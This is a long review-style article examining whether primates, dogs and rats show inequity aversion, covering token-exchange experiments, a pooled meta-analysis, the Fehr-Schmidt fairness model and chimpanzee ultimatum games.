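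The order of the conditions mattered in another way too. The median refusal rate was 16.7% for monkeys that began with a partner and 0% for those that began alone. In the simpler model, this order had nearly as large an effect on the odds of refusal as whether a human or a machine gave out the food. None of the hypotheses predicts this, and with twelve monkeys it is hard to know whether the difference came from the order itself or from the particular animals in each group.

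An anecdote from the experiment also supports the frustration explanation. The partner monkey, which had earned good food throughout the unequal sessions, was extremely difficult to motivate when it had to work for poor food in the equal ones. The subjects had been getting poor food all along and accepted it without much trouble.

Food expectation could still explain the refusals if animals expect better food from people than from machines. Titchener and colleagues mention that caregivers routinely fed both their macaques and the Leipzig chimpanzees by hand. These animals would have years of evidence that people bring good food and much less evidence about machines. Expectations based on that history might lead them to refuse more often with a human, even if they didn't feel that the human had let them down. Titchener and colleagues suggest testing animals that are used to automatic dispensers,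 and comparing familiar experimenters with strangers or with people the animals dislike, such as the local vet.

### Six bonobos

Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions*, which reports two studies of six bonobos at Leipzig Zoo. In Study 1, a token-exchange task much like the capuchins', a bonobo handed back a plastic tube for a piece of carrot or apple, and its partner got either the same food or a grape. Both foods stayed in view throughout, so the presence of grapes alone could not explain a difference between the conditions.

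Radovanović and colleagues combined their results with the bonobo data from *Are Apes Inequity Averse?* (Bräuer, Call and Tomasello, 2009), for a total of nine bonobos and 2,027 trials. The odds that a bonobo would exchange its token were 3.25 times as high when its partner got the same food as when the partner got a grape. The odds are the probability of exchanging divided by the probability of refusing, so a ratio of 3.25 can reflect a small difference in probability. For example, if a bonobo exchanged on 90% of unequal trials (an invented figure), its odds would be 9 to 1 on those trials and about 29 to 1 on equal trials, where it would exchange 97% of the time.

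Refusals were rare in the new data, occurring in 57 of 1,138 trials. The effect was significant in each dataset separately, but the statistical evidence was much stronger in the older one. The 2009 paper had analysed the bonobos together with chimpanzees and orangutans, and so did not report inequity aversion.

Radovanović and colleagues describe the effect as stable in their text but unstable in the caption of the figure that shows it, so it isn't entirely clear how robust they think it is. The caption may just be a mistake, because in the text they call a different result from Study 1 unstable, namely that bonobos tolerated inequality better from partners with whom they groomed more. Even so, their check for stability was fairly weak. They removed one pair of bonobos at a time and found that the result held, but there were 46 pairs and only nine subjects, so removing a pair would usually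 leave most of an unusual bonobo's data in place.

If the effect is real, it supports claim 1, because what the partner got changed what the bonobos did. The bonobos may have disliked having less, as claim 2 says. But the partner's grape may instead have raised their expectations, or they may have been disappointed in a human who had just shown she was willing to give grapes away. Study 2 was meant to rule out these alternatives.

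Study 2 used the chimpanzee design, with three bonobos in the human group and three in the machine group. The bonobos refused most often when a machine gave out the food and a partner was getting the better piece. If social disappointment caused these refusals, they should have been rare, because no human was in the room to disappoint the bonobos. The mere sight of good food can't explain the result either, since the bonobos also saw the machine deliver good food to the empty side when they were alone.

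But inequity aversion predicts that a partner would also increase refusals when a human gives out the food. By the model's estimates, the bonobos instead refused least when a human gave out the food and a partner was present. That is especially odd because in Study 1 they had refused more often when a human gave their partner better food. Radovanović and colleagues say they have no plausible explanation.

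There were also very few animals. To see how much this matters, suppose that the distributor makes no difference, that a partner simply bothers some bonobos more than others, and that the researchers divided the bonobos at random. The number of ways to choose three bonobos out of six for the machine group is

$$\binom{6}{3} = \frac{6!}{3!\,3!} = 20$$

With three bonobos in each group, there is a 1 in 20 chance that the three most bothered by a partner all end up with the machine, and a 1 in 10 chance that they all end up in the same group. A two-sided test that treated each bonobo as a single data point could therefore never give a P value below 0.1. The researchers got a P value of about 0.003 by analysing 501 trials. Their model allows for differences between individuals, but it estimates the size of those differences from only three animals per group.

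The machine group also had all its sessions with a partner before its solo sessions, because Radovanović and colleagues had to repeat the solo sessions after finding a fault in how the machine delivered food to the empty side. The bonobos might have refused more at first because the machine was strange to them. However, refusals tended to rise over sessions in the experiment as a whole, and the faulty solo sessions had given very similar results.

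The machine condition is still the best evidence for claim 2 in these three experiments. A bonobo that refuses more often when another bonobo is eating the good food, with no human present, may well dislike having less than the other. The remaining alternative is that it expects good food only when it sees another bonobo get some. In that case claim 1 would hold without claim 2.

The condition with a human in charge might offer a hint of claim 4. An animal that thought the human was wrong to treat two individuals unequally should have refused most when it had a partner and a human was in charge. None of the three species did. The chimpanzees refused less in that condition than when they were alone with the human, and the macaques and bonobos appeared to do the same.

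Radovanović and colleagues speculate that bonobos may be more willing than chimpanzees to accept whatever a human decides to give them, or less inclined to think the human might change her mind. They suggest an experiment in which a human prepares the rewards and leaves before the bonobo receives them. If the bonobos then refused as often as they did with the machine, that would suggest they had minded the inequality all along but were reluctant to refuse food in front of a person.

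## What do two decades of studies show when pooled?

One or two unusual animals can determine the result of an experiment on six bonobos or nine chimpanzees. But researchers have now run dozens of these experiments, and capuchins are among the species they have tested most.

### The capuchin record

The clearest support for the 2003 result came from the same research group. In *Inequity responses of monkeys modified by effort*, van Wolkenten, Brosnan and de Waal (2007) tested 13 adult capuchins and again found more refusals when a partner got better food. They also varied whether the better food was in view, to test whether the monkeys refused out of greed for the best food or frustration at missing it. They concluded that neither explained the refusals. How strongly the monkeys reacted depended on how hard they had to work.

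Other studies found no effect of unequal rewards. In Addessi and Visalberghi's token experiment, seven subjects sat beside their partners, and the partner's food made no difference. *Capuchin monkeys, Cebus apella, show no evidence for inequity aversion* (McAuliffe, Chang and colleagues, 2015) used a different task, in which six subjects sat opposite their partners and pressed one of two buttons to accept or reject a division of food. These monkeys showed no aversion to getting either less or more than their partners.

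Talbot, Parrish and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Reward Quality and Quantity and Spatial Proximity*, got a mixed result that may help explain the others. They tested 13 capuchins in two American laboratories, using foods the monkeys reliably ranked as best, middling and worst. Every monkey had to be willing to eat even the worst food ten times in a row. When a monkey got the worst food, its odds of refusing were about 2.1 times as high if its partner got something better as if both got the same. There was no such increase when it got the middling food and its partner got a grape.

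At one of the laboratories, the middling food was cucumber, so the most famous pair of foods in the field produced no inequity effect there. The effect did appear when bell pepper replaced cucumber. Talbot and colleagues suggest that middling food may be too good for even a frustrated monkey to refuse. If so, monkeys may mind unequal rewards more often than they refuse them.

Another condition suggests that the partner matters. When the experimenter showed both monkeys the better food and then gave both the worse, they refused no more often than usual. But they took about a third of a second longer to return the token, almost exactly the same delay as when the partner actually got the better food. They seem to have noticed the missing food in both cases, but refused more often only when the partner got it.

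A monkey that got one Cheerio while its partner got five (or three, at the other laboratory) traded as usual. This counts against claim 2, that the monkey dislikes having less than its partner. But a single Cheerio may have been too good to refuse, since four of the five monkeys later given a choice preferred a Cheerio to the worst food.

In *Capuchins (Sapajus apella) and their aversion to inequity*, Schweinfurth and Call (2021) reviewed 17 capuchin studies, with a median sample of eight animals. Inequity aversion appeared in about half of the token-exchange experiments, in most of those where a monkey pulled a bar or drawer to deliver food, and in none where the monkeys got food without working for it. The results also depended heavily on the laboratory. Two associated laboratories in Atlanta consistently found an effect with tokens, while one in Rome found none in any of three tasks.

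### Pooling the raw data

In November 2024, Oded Ritov, a psychologist at Berkeley, and three colleagues published *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, which pooled raw data from earlier studies. Simply counting successes and failures would have given a study of five monkeys as much weight as a study of 24. The team requested data from 30 eligible studies and was able to use 23 of the datasets, which covered 302 animals of 18 species and 60,430 observations. Jan Engelmann, one of the four researchers, had proposed the social disappointment hypothesis and so might have had a stake in the result, but the team had published its main analysis plan before collecting any data.

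Ritov and colleagues fitted three statistical models, each of which asks whether something makes an animal more likely to refuse.

- **Model 1** asks whether animals refuse more when a partner gets better food, or the same food for less work. This was the planned test of inequity aversion.
- **Model 2** asks whether they refuse more when an experimenter handles better food in front of them or a partner eats some, whether or not the partner is the one who gets it.
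- **Model 3** looks only at trials where better food was on show in this way, and asks whether refusals go up further if the partner is treated better.

The team added Models 2 and 3 after making its plan, so these models deserve somewhat less trust than Model 1. Model 3 is still the most informative, because it makes the comparison Wynne wanted in 2004, between a grape given to another monkey and a grape given to nobody. Model 2 alone cannot separate disappointment from a dislike of inequality, because trials in which a partner gets a grape also count as trials in which a grape is visible.

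All three models also allow the effect to differ between species, studies and individual animals, so that many trials from a few monkeys don't count as evidence from many monkeys. Talbot and colleagues' model allowed for differences between capuchins in how often they refused overall, but not in how much the partner's food affected them. Leaving out that second kind of difference tends to make a result look more certain than it is.

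### How large are the effects?

Each model gives a coefficient on a logarithmic scale, and raising *e* to that power turns it into an odds ratio. In Model 1, the coefficient is 0.257, so treating the partner better multiplies the odds of refusal by about 1.29. Suppose that an animal normally refuses 10% of the time (an invented figure). Its odds of refusing are then 0.10/0.90, and the model predicts

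$$\frac{0.10}{0.90} \times e^{0.257} \approx 0.144, \qquad \frac{0.144}{1 + 0.144} \approx 0.126$$

Refusals would rise from 10% to 12.6%. The table gives the same calculation for all three models, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| What changes | Odds ratio | A 10% refusal rate becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Partner is treated better (Model 1) | 1.29 (0.97 to 1.72) | 12.6% (9.7% to 16.1%) |
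| Better food is on show (Model 2) | 1.67 (1.11 to 2.60) | 15.7% (11.0% to 22.4%) |
| Partner is treated better, with better food on show either way (Model 3) | 1.00 (0.68 to 1.41) | 10.0% (7.0% to 13.6%) |

The effect of having better food on show is statistically significant (P = 0.03), but the effect of treating the partner better is not (P = 0.09). Model 3 suggests that even the small increase seen when the partner was treated better came from the food being on show. When better food was on show, treating the partner better made no difference on average.

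The famous 2003 experiment fits this pattern better than one might expect. The capuchins' odds of refusing were about 12.7 times as high in the inequality test as in the equality test, but slightly lower than in the food control, which had grapes but no partner (an odds ratio of about 0.8). The effort control fits less well, because the capuchins refused twice as often there as in the inequality test.

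### What the null result leaves open

*Do animals get jealous like people* (Vet Candy, 2024) quoted Ritov as saying that any effect is "very weak and might show up in very specific settings". This fairly describes the average effect. The meta-analysis's discussion section goes further, suggesting that animals do not have disadvantageous inequity aversion at all, which the data support less well.

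A P value above 0.05 means that the data are reasonably compatible with no effect, but they may be just as compatible with a small one. The comparison of probabilities from Bayes' theorem, applied to the Model 1 figures, gives a rough check. The pooled result is about four times as probable if the true average odds ratio is 1.3 as if there is no effect. It is also roughly 40 times as probable if there is no effect as if the average is 2.1, the effect size that Talbot and colleagues reported for the worst food. The data therefore count strongly against a large average effect but not against a small one. To show that the effect is absent for practical purposes, researchers would first have to decide what size of effect would matter, and then show that the interval excludes it.

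The average effect could also be zero if seeing a partner eat grapes makes some animals resentful and others keener to eat, and these effects cancel out.

For capuchins alone, the pooled data decide very little. They come from five studies and 43 animals.

| Capuchins only | Odds ratio | A 10% refusal rate becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Partner is treated better | 1.45 (0.75 to 2.66) | 13.9% (7.6% to 22.8%) |
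| Better food is on show | 2.66 (0.74 to 10.2) | 22.8% (7.6% to 53%) |

Neither effect is significant. If the first row proved that capuchins don't mind inequality, the second would also prove that they aren't disappointed by missing a grape. The intervals are wide because there are only five studies and their results are inconsistent.

Ritov and colleagues couldn't obtain data from seven studies, but only one of these had reported inequity aversion, so including them probably would not have turned the pooled result in its favour. The age of the data is a bigger limitation. The team searched the literature in March 2021 and added only two later papers, so Radovanović and colleagues' 2025 evidence from bonobos came too late to be included.

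### Does the effect need the right conditions?

Defenders of inequity aversion can reply that it appears only under certain conditions, and that pooling mixes experiments that met those conditions with experiments that didn't. This reply deserves consideration, because small changes in procedure can greatly affect how animals behave. Talbot and colleagues mention that squirrel monkeys and marmosets find a hidden reward more reliably when there are nine possible hiding places than when there are two, apparently because guessing succeeds so rarely with nine that they attend to the task.

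Effort is the best-supported of these conditions. Schweinfurth and Call argue that it also counts against frustration, because a monkey that gets free cucumber while its neighbour gets free grapes has as much reason to be frustrated, yet it eats the cucumber. But a disappointed monkey may well think cucumber is worth eating but not worth working for. A monkey with a token can also refuse in two ways, by keeping the token or by rejecting the food, while a monkey without one can only reject the food. In Talbot and colleagues' experiment, monkeys kept the token in 58% of refusals.

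Effort cannot explain the pooled result, because Ritov and colleagues left out every condition in which the subject didn't have to work. They had planned to test whether work made a difference, but only one study had the conditions they needed.

Seating is a less promising explanation. De Waal told Schweinfurth and Call that animals sitting side by side are more likely to show inequity aversion, and most of the positive capuchin results come from that arrangement. However, monkeys that faced each other also showed an effect in three experiments with drawers. Talbot and colleagues tested six of their monkeys with and without a clear barrier between them, and the barrier did not change their response to inequity.

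The evidence on sex and relationships is contradictory. One chimpanzee study in the pooled data found inequity aversion only in males, and another only in females. Chimpanzees in one experiment tolerated inequity better from partners they had known longer, whereas capuchins in another reacted more strongly when the partner was familiar. Researchers have also reported effects of age, rank and personality. In one study, more extraverted and less agreeable chimpanzees objected more to unequal rewards.

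Some of these findings may be real, but chance alone would produce a few of them. Suppose that inequity has no effect, and that researchers divide their animals in two by each of five characteristics and test every half separately. If the ten tests were independent (in practice they would overlap), the probability of at least one false positive at the usual threshold would be

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

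Schweinfurth and Call found a less obvious pattern when they asked laboratories how they fed their capuchins. Monkeys that had plenty of food around the time of testing tended to show inequity aversion, while those fed only at fixed times tended not to. They suggest that it may be a trait of monkeys with enough food to refuse some. One laboratory fed its monkeys in the evening, tested them the next morning and still found the effect. Schweinfurth and Call's explanation is that those monkeys expected more food straight after the test. This may be true, but it is the kind of explanation people look for after seeing the result. They acknowledge that their information comes from only five research facilities and cannot show that feeding causes the difference.

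Even if feeding does matter, it doesn't favour inequity aversion over disappointment, because a well-fed monkey can more easily refuse cucumber whatever its reason. Ritov and colleagues make the same point about hunger and how much better one food is than the other, both of which should affect disappointment too. If poor conditions had hidden the animals' dislike of inequality, they should also have hidden the effect of displaying better food, but that effect appeared in the pooled data.

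### Dogs that get nothing

The meta-analysis also leaves out dogs, which have provided some of the most consistent positive evidence. According to *Inequity aversion in dogs*, researchers had tested more than 140 dogs by 2018. In the original experiment, two pet dogs from the same household sat side by side and gave a paw on command, for bread or for sausage. A dog that got bread while its companion got sausage carried on as usual. A dog that got nothing while its companion was rewarded stopped giving its paw sooner than when it was alone and unrewarded. It also yawned, scratched and licked its lips more, all signs of stress.

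Two later studies found the same pattern, one in 32 new dogs and the other in dogs and wolves that pressed a buzzer. These results are more consistent than those from capuchins, but they are not independent, because Friederike Range, a co-author of the review, worked on all three studies. The comparison with a dog working alone also suggests that the companion matters, as claim 1 says. But the original researchers also tested dogs when neither animal got a reward. The dogs gave up only slightly later than when the companion was rewarded, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The dogs did show fewer signs of stress when neither was rewarded.

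Ritov and colleagues excluded dogs because most dog studies count how many times an animal obeys before it gives up, which they couldn't combine with records of single acceptances and refusals. They also required the subject to get some reward on every trial. Even if the dog studies had measured refusals the same way, this rule would have excluded the condition in which dogs reliably object, where they get no reward, and kept the one in which they mostly don't mind.

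Experiments in which the animal chooses between distributions were not eligible either. In one such experiment, each dog chose between a trainer who had given it and a companion one piece of food each and a trainer who had given it one piece and the companion three. The dogs preferred the second trainer, probably because that trainer seemed to have more food, so their choice is weak evidence about fairness.

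### Cooperation outside the family

Much of this research tests an evolutionary hypothesis that Brosnan has developed. Animals that regularly cooperate with non-relatives risk having a partner take most of the proceeds. An animal that notices it is getting less can look for a better partner, as she explained to Live Science in *Monkeys Fuss Over Inequality*. Inequity aversion should therefore have evolved in species that cooperate in this way and be rare in others.

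The early results fitted quite well with a link between cooperation and inequity aversion. Capuchins and chimpanzees, which cooperate with non-relatives, seemed to object to inequity, whereas orangutans and squirrel monkeys, which cooperate much less, did not. Oberliessen and Kalenscher point out that failures to find inequity aversion in cooperative species are harder to explain. These include results from cleaner fish and dogs, and from some of the capuchin and chimpanzee studies. *Different Responses to Reward Comparisons by Three Primate Species* (Freeman, Sullivan and colleagues, 2013) refined the idea by suggesting that pair-bonding or shared parental care may influence how these responses evolve. Marmosets, which raise their young cooperatively, were one of the three species and showed no inequity aversion, although six marmosets in another experiment did.

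Ritov and colleagues wanted to test cooperative species separately, but the hypothesis does not specify how cooperative a species must be to qualify. Gorillas, for example, cooperate with non-relatives, yet researchers counted their indifference to inequity as support for the hypothesis because gorillas cooperate less than chimpanzees. The team therefore analysed the species in which someone had already reported inequity aversion, all of which are cooperative. This choice should favour a positive result, since it keeps the studies that found one, but the odds ratio for a better-treated partner was 1.22 (0.83 to 1.77), slightly lower than for all species together.

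Squirrel monkeys show that the hypothesis is hard to test without a clear threshold for what counts as a cooperative species. *Female squirrel monkeys (Saimiri boliviensis) responses to inequity* describes an experiment on females in groups, chosen because females are the most likely members of this generally uncooperative species to cooperate. For some foods, they refused more often when the rest of the group got something better, but they also refused more often when every monkey got less than it expected. If the first reaction was inequity aversion, it could count against the hypothesis, because the species rarely cooperates, or in its favour, because the females sometimes do. A fairer test would rank species by how much they cooperate with non-relatives before testing how they respond to unequal rewards.

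## Is refusing an unequal reward a choice for equality?

When the girl threw her half cookie on the ground, she had none and her brother still had a whole one, so their shares became less equal. A monkey that refuses cucumber while its partner eats a grape also makes their shares less equal. So even if capuchins do react to what a partner gets, as some experiments suggest, they may not be choosing equality.

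### Giving the dislike of inequality a number

Brosnan and de Waal took their definition of inequity aversion from economics. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), call people inequity-averse if they will give up some of their own payoff to make an outcome more equal. For two individuals, $i$ and $j$, with payoffs $x_i$ and $x_j$, the model gives $i$'s utility as

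$$U_i = x_i - \alpha \max(x_j - x_i,\, 0) - \beta \max(x_i - x_j,\, 0)$$

The first term is what $i$ gets. The second subtracts something if $i$ has less than $j$, and alpha is how much each unit of the shortfall bothers $i$. The third subtracts something if $i$ has more than $j$, and beta is how much each unit of the excess bothers $i$. Only one penalty can apply at a time, and neither applies if the payoffs are equal.

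Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind having less at least as much as having more, so beta is never larger than alpha. They also keep beta between 0 and 1. Someone with a beta of 1 would throw away a dollar just to reduce her lead over someone else, which they find very implausible. They put no upper limit on alpha. Someone with an alpha of 4 who has less than another person would pay a dollar to make that person lose $1.25.

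This model represents claim 2, that the monkey dislikes having less than its partner, and adds a dislike of having more. It cannot represent claim 4, because $i$ doesn't care how anyone divides things among other people.

### Refusing makes the gap wider

Suppose that a piece of cucumber is worth 1 to a monkey and a grape is worth 3. The partner has its grape whatever the monkey does. If the monkey accepts the cucumber, it is 2 behind, and if it refuses, it is 3 behind:

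$$U(\text{accept}) = 1 - 2\alpha, \qquad U(\text{refuse}) = 0 - 3\alpha$$

Accepting is better by $1 + \alpha$, which is positive for every $\alpha$ the model allows, so the model never predicts a refusal. The more a monkey minds inequality, the stronger its reason to eat the cucumber. Changing the values of the foods does not change this prediction, as long as the monkey prefers cucumber to nothing.

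In *Inequity Aversion in Capuchins?*, Henrich (2004) objected to the 2003 experiment. As Fletcher explains the objection, monkeys that were doing what people do in bargaining experiments should have accepted the cucumber, because accepting it would have reduced the inequality.

Brosnan and de Waal replied that their monkeys could not change how the rewards were divided, and so could not actively avoid inequality. They had wanted to know whether the monkeys would at least recognise it. They considered sacrificing something to change what another individual gets to be one possible precursor of the human response, but had mainly studied a different one.

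This is a reasonable defence of the experiment, but it abandons the definition the researchers had borrowed from Fehr and Schmidt, in which inequity aversion is a willingness to give up some reward for a more equal outcome. The monkeys could not make the outcome more equal by giving up a reward, so they could not show whether they were willing to do so.

The same reasoning applies to monkeys that accept the cucumber. Fehr and Schmidt discuss an experiment in which one person offered a share of some money to several others, and one of those who accepted got it. By the fifth and last round, 71% of the people receiving offers were willing to accept an offer of zero. Fehr and Schmidt argue that such people may still care about equality, because each can see that somebody else will accept, so refusing would not make the outcome equal. A capuchin that calmly eats its cucumber beside a grape-eating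 partner might likewise hate the inequality and have no better option.

### When refusing does make things equal

In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything, so refusing costs that player the offered share but leaves the two players equal.

If the proposer keeps 3 and offers 1, accepting is still worth $1 - 2\alpha$ to the second player, but refusing is now worth 0. The model predicts a refusal when $1 - 2\alpha$ is negative, which means an alpha above 0.5. More generally, a player should refuse any share of the total smaller than

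$$s' = \frac{\alpha}{1 + 2\alpha}$$

An alpha of 0.5 gives a threshold of 0.25, or 1 out of a total of 4. People often refuse small shares in this game, and in the experiments Fehr and Schmidt collected, only about 4% of offers were below a fifth of the total.

The capuchin task is more like an impunity game, in which the second player can refuse her own share but the proposer keeps his regardless. The table compares the two games for a player with an alpha of 1, who minds a shortfall as much as she values a gain of the same size.

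| Game | Utility of accepting 1 | Utility of refusing | The model predicts refusal if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum game | −1 | 0 | Alpha is above 0.5 |
| Impunity game | −1 | −3 | Never |

Henrich's objection shows that a wish for equal payoffs, at least as Fehr and Schmidt define it, cannot explain this kind of refusal in monkeys or people. It doesn't show that the monkeys behaved unlike people, because people also refuse unfair offers in impunity games, and according to Oberliessen and Kalenscher they do so often.

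Unlike the human proposer in the impunity game, who chose the unfair division, the monkey's partner had only traded a stone for a grape. If the monkey was objecting to someone's behaviour, the obvious target was the experimenter.

### Refusal as a protest

One reply to Henrich is that the refusals are protests, which might benefit the monkey later even though they make the outcome more unequal now. Brosnan and de Waal (2014) see the refusals as a response to a threat to the benefits of cooperation. Brosnan (2023), in *A comparative perspective on the human sense of justice*, argues that an animal can lose some food in the short term and still gain overall if protesting helps it avoid bad partners.

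A refusal might also work as a commitment. Somebody known for rejecting bad deals will be offered fewer of them, but she has to reject them even when she loses something by it, or nobody will believe she means it. An animal that got angry enough to throw away good food could get the same benefit without planning anything.

These are plausible accounts of why refusing might have evolved, but they don't require the monkey to care about equality. Suppose that a monkey refuses the first of 25 pieces of cucumber, and that this has a probability $p$ of persuading the experimenter to give it grapes for the other 24 trades. It loses 1 by refusing and can expect to gain 2 on each later trade if the protest works, so refusing is worthwhile if

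$$24 \times 2p > 1, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{1}{48} \approx 0.02$$

A completely selfish monkey, interested in its partner only as evidence that grapes were available, would have good reason to make a fuss if doing so gave it even a 2% chance of getting one.

A monkey that was protesting to get a better reward should have stopped once it found that protesting didn't work. The experimenters in 2003 never gave in, yet refusals tended to rise over the session when a partner was getting grapes. This counts against a calculated protest, but the monkeys could still have been protesting out of anger.

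A protest makes more sense if it also affects the other animal. Brosnan, Freeman and de Waal (2006) gave pairs of capuchins a task in which both had to pull to bring in the food, so a monkey unhappy with its share could stop pulling and deprive its partner as well. They concluded that a pair's success depended on the partner's behaviour rather than on how the rewards were distributed.

More recently, *Anything for a cheerio* describes a game in which two capuchins each chose one of two options, and what they got depended on both choices. When they coordinated, one monkey received twice as much as the other. They still coordinated nearly 80% of the time and showed no increase in scratching, a common sign of stress. The researchers point out that cooperation often declined in earlier experiments with unequal rewards, but that those tasks usually required physical effort.

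Animals may also object in ways that a count of refusals misses. Brosnan notes that dogs often accept a worse reward than their companion's but afterwards spend less time with both the companion and the experimenter. Her account predicts that an animal will avoid a bad partner. It is less clear why a dog that blamed its companion would also avoid the experimenter, unless it blamed them both or simply found the session unpleasant.

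### Chimpanzees that could leave both with nothing

Researchers have also tested chimpanzees in ultimatum games, where a refusal really would produce equality. In *Bargaining in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, Bueno-Guerra, Völter and colleagues review three earlier experiments and add their own.

In the first, by Keith Jensen and colleagues in 2007, one chimpanzee, the proposer, chose between two divisions of food, such as five pieces each, or eight for itself and two for its partner. It pulled a rod that brought the food halfway, and the partner could then pull another rod to deliver it to both. If the partner did nothing for 60 seconds, neither got any. Partners never refused an offer that contained food, and proposers made little effort to be fair. Jensen and colleagues concluded that chimpanzees are rational maximisers, meaning that they take whatever they can get regardless of what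 others receive.

Darby Proctor and colleagues reached a very different conclusion in 2013. In their experiment, one animal, the proposer, chose between two tokens. One was worth three pieces of food to each animal, and the other was worth five to the proposer and one to its partner. The proposer passed the chosen token to the partner, which could accept by handing it to an experimenter or refuse by keeping it for 30 seconds. Proposers picked the equal token more often in this game than in a test where the partner could not refuse, so they seemed to take the partner's likely response into account.

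Joseph Henrich and Joan Silk objected that the change was no greater than chance in two of the three pairs. Brosnan and de Waal answered that the chimpanzees may have been trying to prevent a conflict. But no responder in the experiment refused anything, so the proposers had no obvious way to learn to expect one.

The designs differed in several ways that could have affected the results. Jensen's chimpanzees saw the food itself, while Proctor's had to remember what each token was worth. Proctor's responders also faced a human who was begging for the token, and nobody had trained them to understand that they could refuse. Jensen's chimpanzees had to sit still for a minute to refuse, which may be a long time for a chimpanzee. When other researchers made people wait five minutes instead of one minute to refuse an offer, people tended to accept anything so that the next round could start.

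These differences may explain why the two teams disagree about proposers. They agree that responders accept every offer that includes food, which matters more for claim 2 because the responder is the one who gets less. In a third experiment, proposers could steal some of the responder's food before making the offer, and neither chimpanzees nor bonobos refused what was left.

Bueno-Guerra and colleagues shortened the wait to 15 seconds. They tested six chimpanzees in four pairs at Leipzig Zoo, after first making sure the chimpanzees understood the apparatus. A chimpanzee playing alone could eat the food on both sides when a door to the other side was open, and it took this into account when choosing. In the game, the proposer chose between keeping six pieces and giving its partner none, and an alternative that gave the partner three or nine.

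The model makes it possible to compare these offers. If the proposer keeps $p$ pieces and offers $r$, with $r$ smaller than $p$, a responder should refuse when

$$r - \alpha(p - r) < 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \alpha > \frac{r}{p - r}$$

This assumes that each extra piece of food is worth as much as the last.

| Experiment | Proposer keeps / responder gets | Alpha above which the model predicts refusal | Offers refused |
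|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | 8 / 2 | 0.33 | None |
| Proctor and colleagues | 5 / 1 | 0.25 | None |
| Bueno-Guerra and colleagues | 6 / 3 | 1 | None |
| Bueno-Guerra and colleagues | 5 / 3 | 1.5 | None |
| Bueno-Guerra and colleagues | 6 / 0 | 0 | 41.7% |

The offers of three pieces were a weak test, because a chimpanzee could mind inequality quite strongly and still accept them. The offers of nothing were a much better test, because the responder lost no food by refusing and refusal left both animals with nothing. A chimpanzee with any dislike of having less should therefore always have refused. The chimpanzees accepted these offers 58.3% of the time, which is about what one would expect if they didn't care, since an animal that gets nothing either way would then have no reason to prefer either response.

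Chimpanzees may have other reasons to pull the rope when they get nothing for it, such as habit or being happy for their partner to eat. Bueno-Guerra and colleagues deliberately paired animals that were related or tolerated each other well, and a chimpanzee may be especially unwilling to deprive such a partner. But if chimpanzees had a strong wish not to be behind, it ought to have shown up here, where they could have kept the outcome equal without losing any food.

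The proposers don't seem to prefer equality either. If a chimpanzee keeps six pieces, giving its partner three leaves it three ahead, while giving nine leaves it three behind. In the model, having less is at least as bad as having more, so a chimpanzee that fits the model should be at least as willing to give three as nine. But the researchers estimated that the odds of a proposer giving food were about 1.9 times as high when the gift was nine pieces rather than three. The chimpanzees may have been generous, or may just have liked moving the bigger pile, but neither is a preference for equality. Brosnan and colleagues (2010) point out that animals that help one another probably have to tolerate some inequality, because it is hard to keep every interaction even.

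Bueno-Guerra and colleagues suggest that the capuchins refused cucumber and the chimpanzees didn't refuse small offers because only the capuchins had worked for their food. Perhaps primates judge fairness by merit, and nobody deserves any particular share of a windfall. If so, they should object more when a partner gets the same reward for less work. The capuchins in the 2003 study refused most when the partner got its grape without working, but Brosnan reports that later studies found no effect of how much work the partner had to do.

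### Choosing between two divisions

A more direct test of whether an animal prefers equality is to let it choose between an equal and an unequal division, with its own share the same in both. Fletcher did this with male capuchins at the University of Georgia. A monkey could pull either of two drawers, and got one piece of food whichever it chose. One drawer also delivered one piece to a second monkey on the other side, and the other drawer delivered three. In the control condition, the food for the other side dropped into an empty space.

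This time, Fehr and Schmidt's model clearly predicts that any monkey with an alpha above zero should choose the equal drawer, which is worth 1, over the unequal drawer, which is worth $1 - 2\alpha$. The monkey gives up no food by doing so.

Each of seven monkeys made choices with each of the other seven males in the group as a partner. They chose the equal drawer more often than chance when a partner was there (P = 0.022) but not when they were alone (P = 0.727). Contrast with a better reward of their own can't explain this, because the monkeys only got one piece of the same food each time. Disappointment in the experimenter can't explain it either, because the monkeys controlled the division themselves.

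This is better evidence for claim 2 than any number of cucumber refusals, but it comes from one small experiment. Six of the seven monkeys chose the equal drawer more often with a partner than without, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in eight. Only one monkey showed a significant effect individually. Fletcher's direct comparison of the two conditions gave P = 0.038, but her analysis of variance gave F(1,6) = 5.687, which she reports as significant although it corresponds to a P value of about 0.054.

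Oberliessen and Kalenscher describe a similar experiment that Oberliessen and others ran with rats. A rat in a maze chose between a compartment where it and another rat got one pellet each and one where the other rat got three. Some of the rats preferred the equal compartment, but only when the other rat was real and not a toy. The researchers had picked out these rats by how sensitive they were to unequal rewards, though, so the group's clear preference partly reflects that selection.

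A monkey may also choose the equal drawer simply because it doesn't want its partner to have three pieces. Fehr and Schmidt believed that some people enjoy being ahead, though they left such people out of their model, and some monkeys may enjoy it too. Yale Daily News reported on an experiment in which capuchins could punish another monkey when food was divided unequally. Laurie Santos, one of the researchers, described the results as some of the first evidence that motives like spite may not be unique to humans.

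Offering a second choice, in which the unequal option gives the partner nothing, would help to tell these motives apart.

| The monkey's own share / its partner's | Prefers equality | Wants its partner to have more | Wants its partner to have less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 or 1 / 3 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 3 | 1 / 1 |
| 1 / 1 or 1 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 0 |

Two motives could explain either choice on its own. Only a monkey that prefers equality should pick the option of one piece each both times, so the same animals need to face both choices. Oberliessen and Kalenscher recommend testing individuals for both kinds of inequity aversion, partly because an animal that is very sensitive to having less may be less sensitive to others having less.

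McAuliffe and colleagues tested capuchins for aversion to having less than a partner and aversion to having more, and the monkeys showed neither. The researchers modelled their task on experiments with children, who will give up rewards to avoid either outcome. The monkeys cared only about the food they were offered, and neither their choices nor their reaction times changed when a partner was present.

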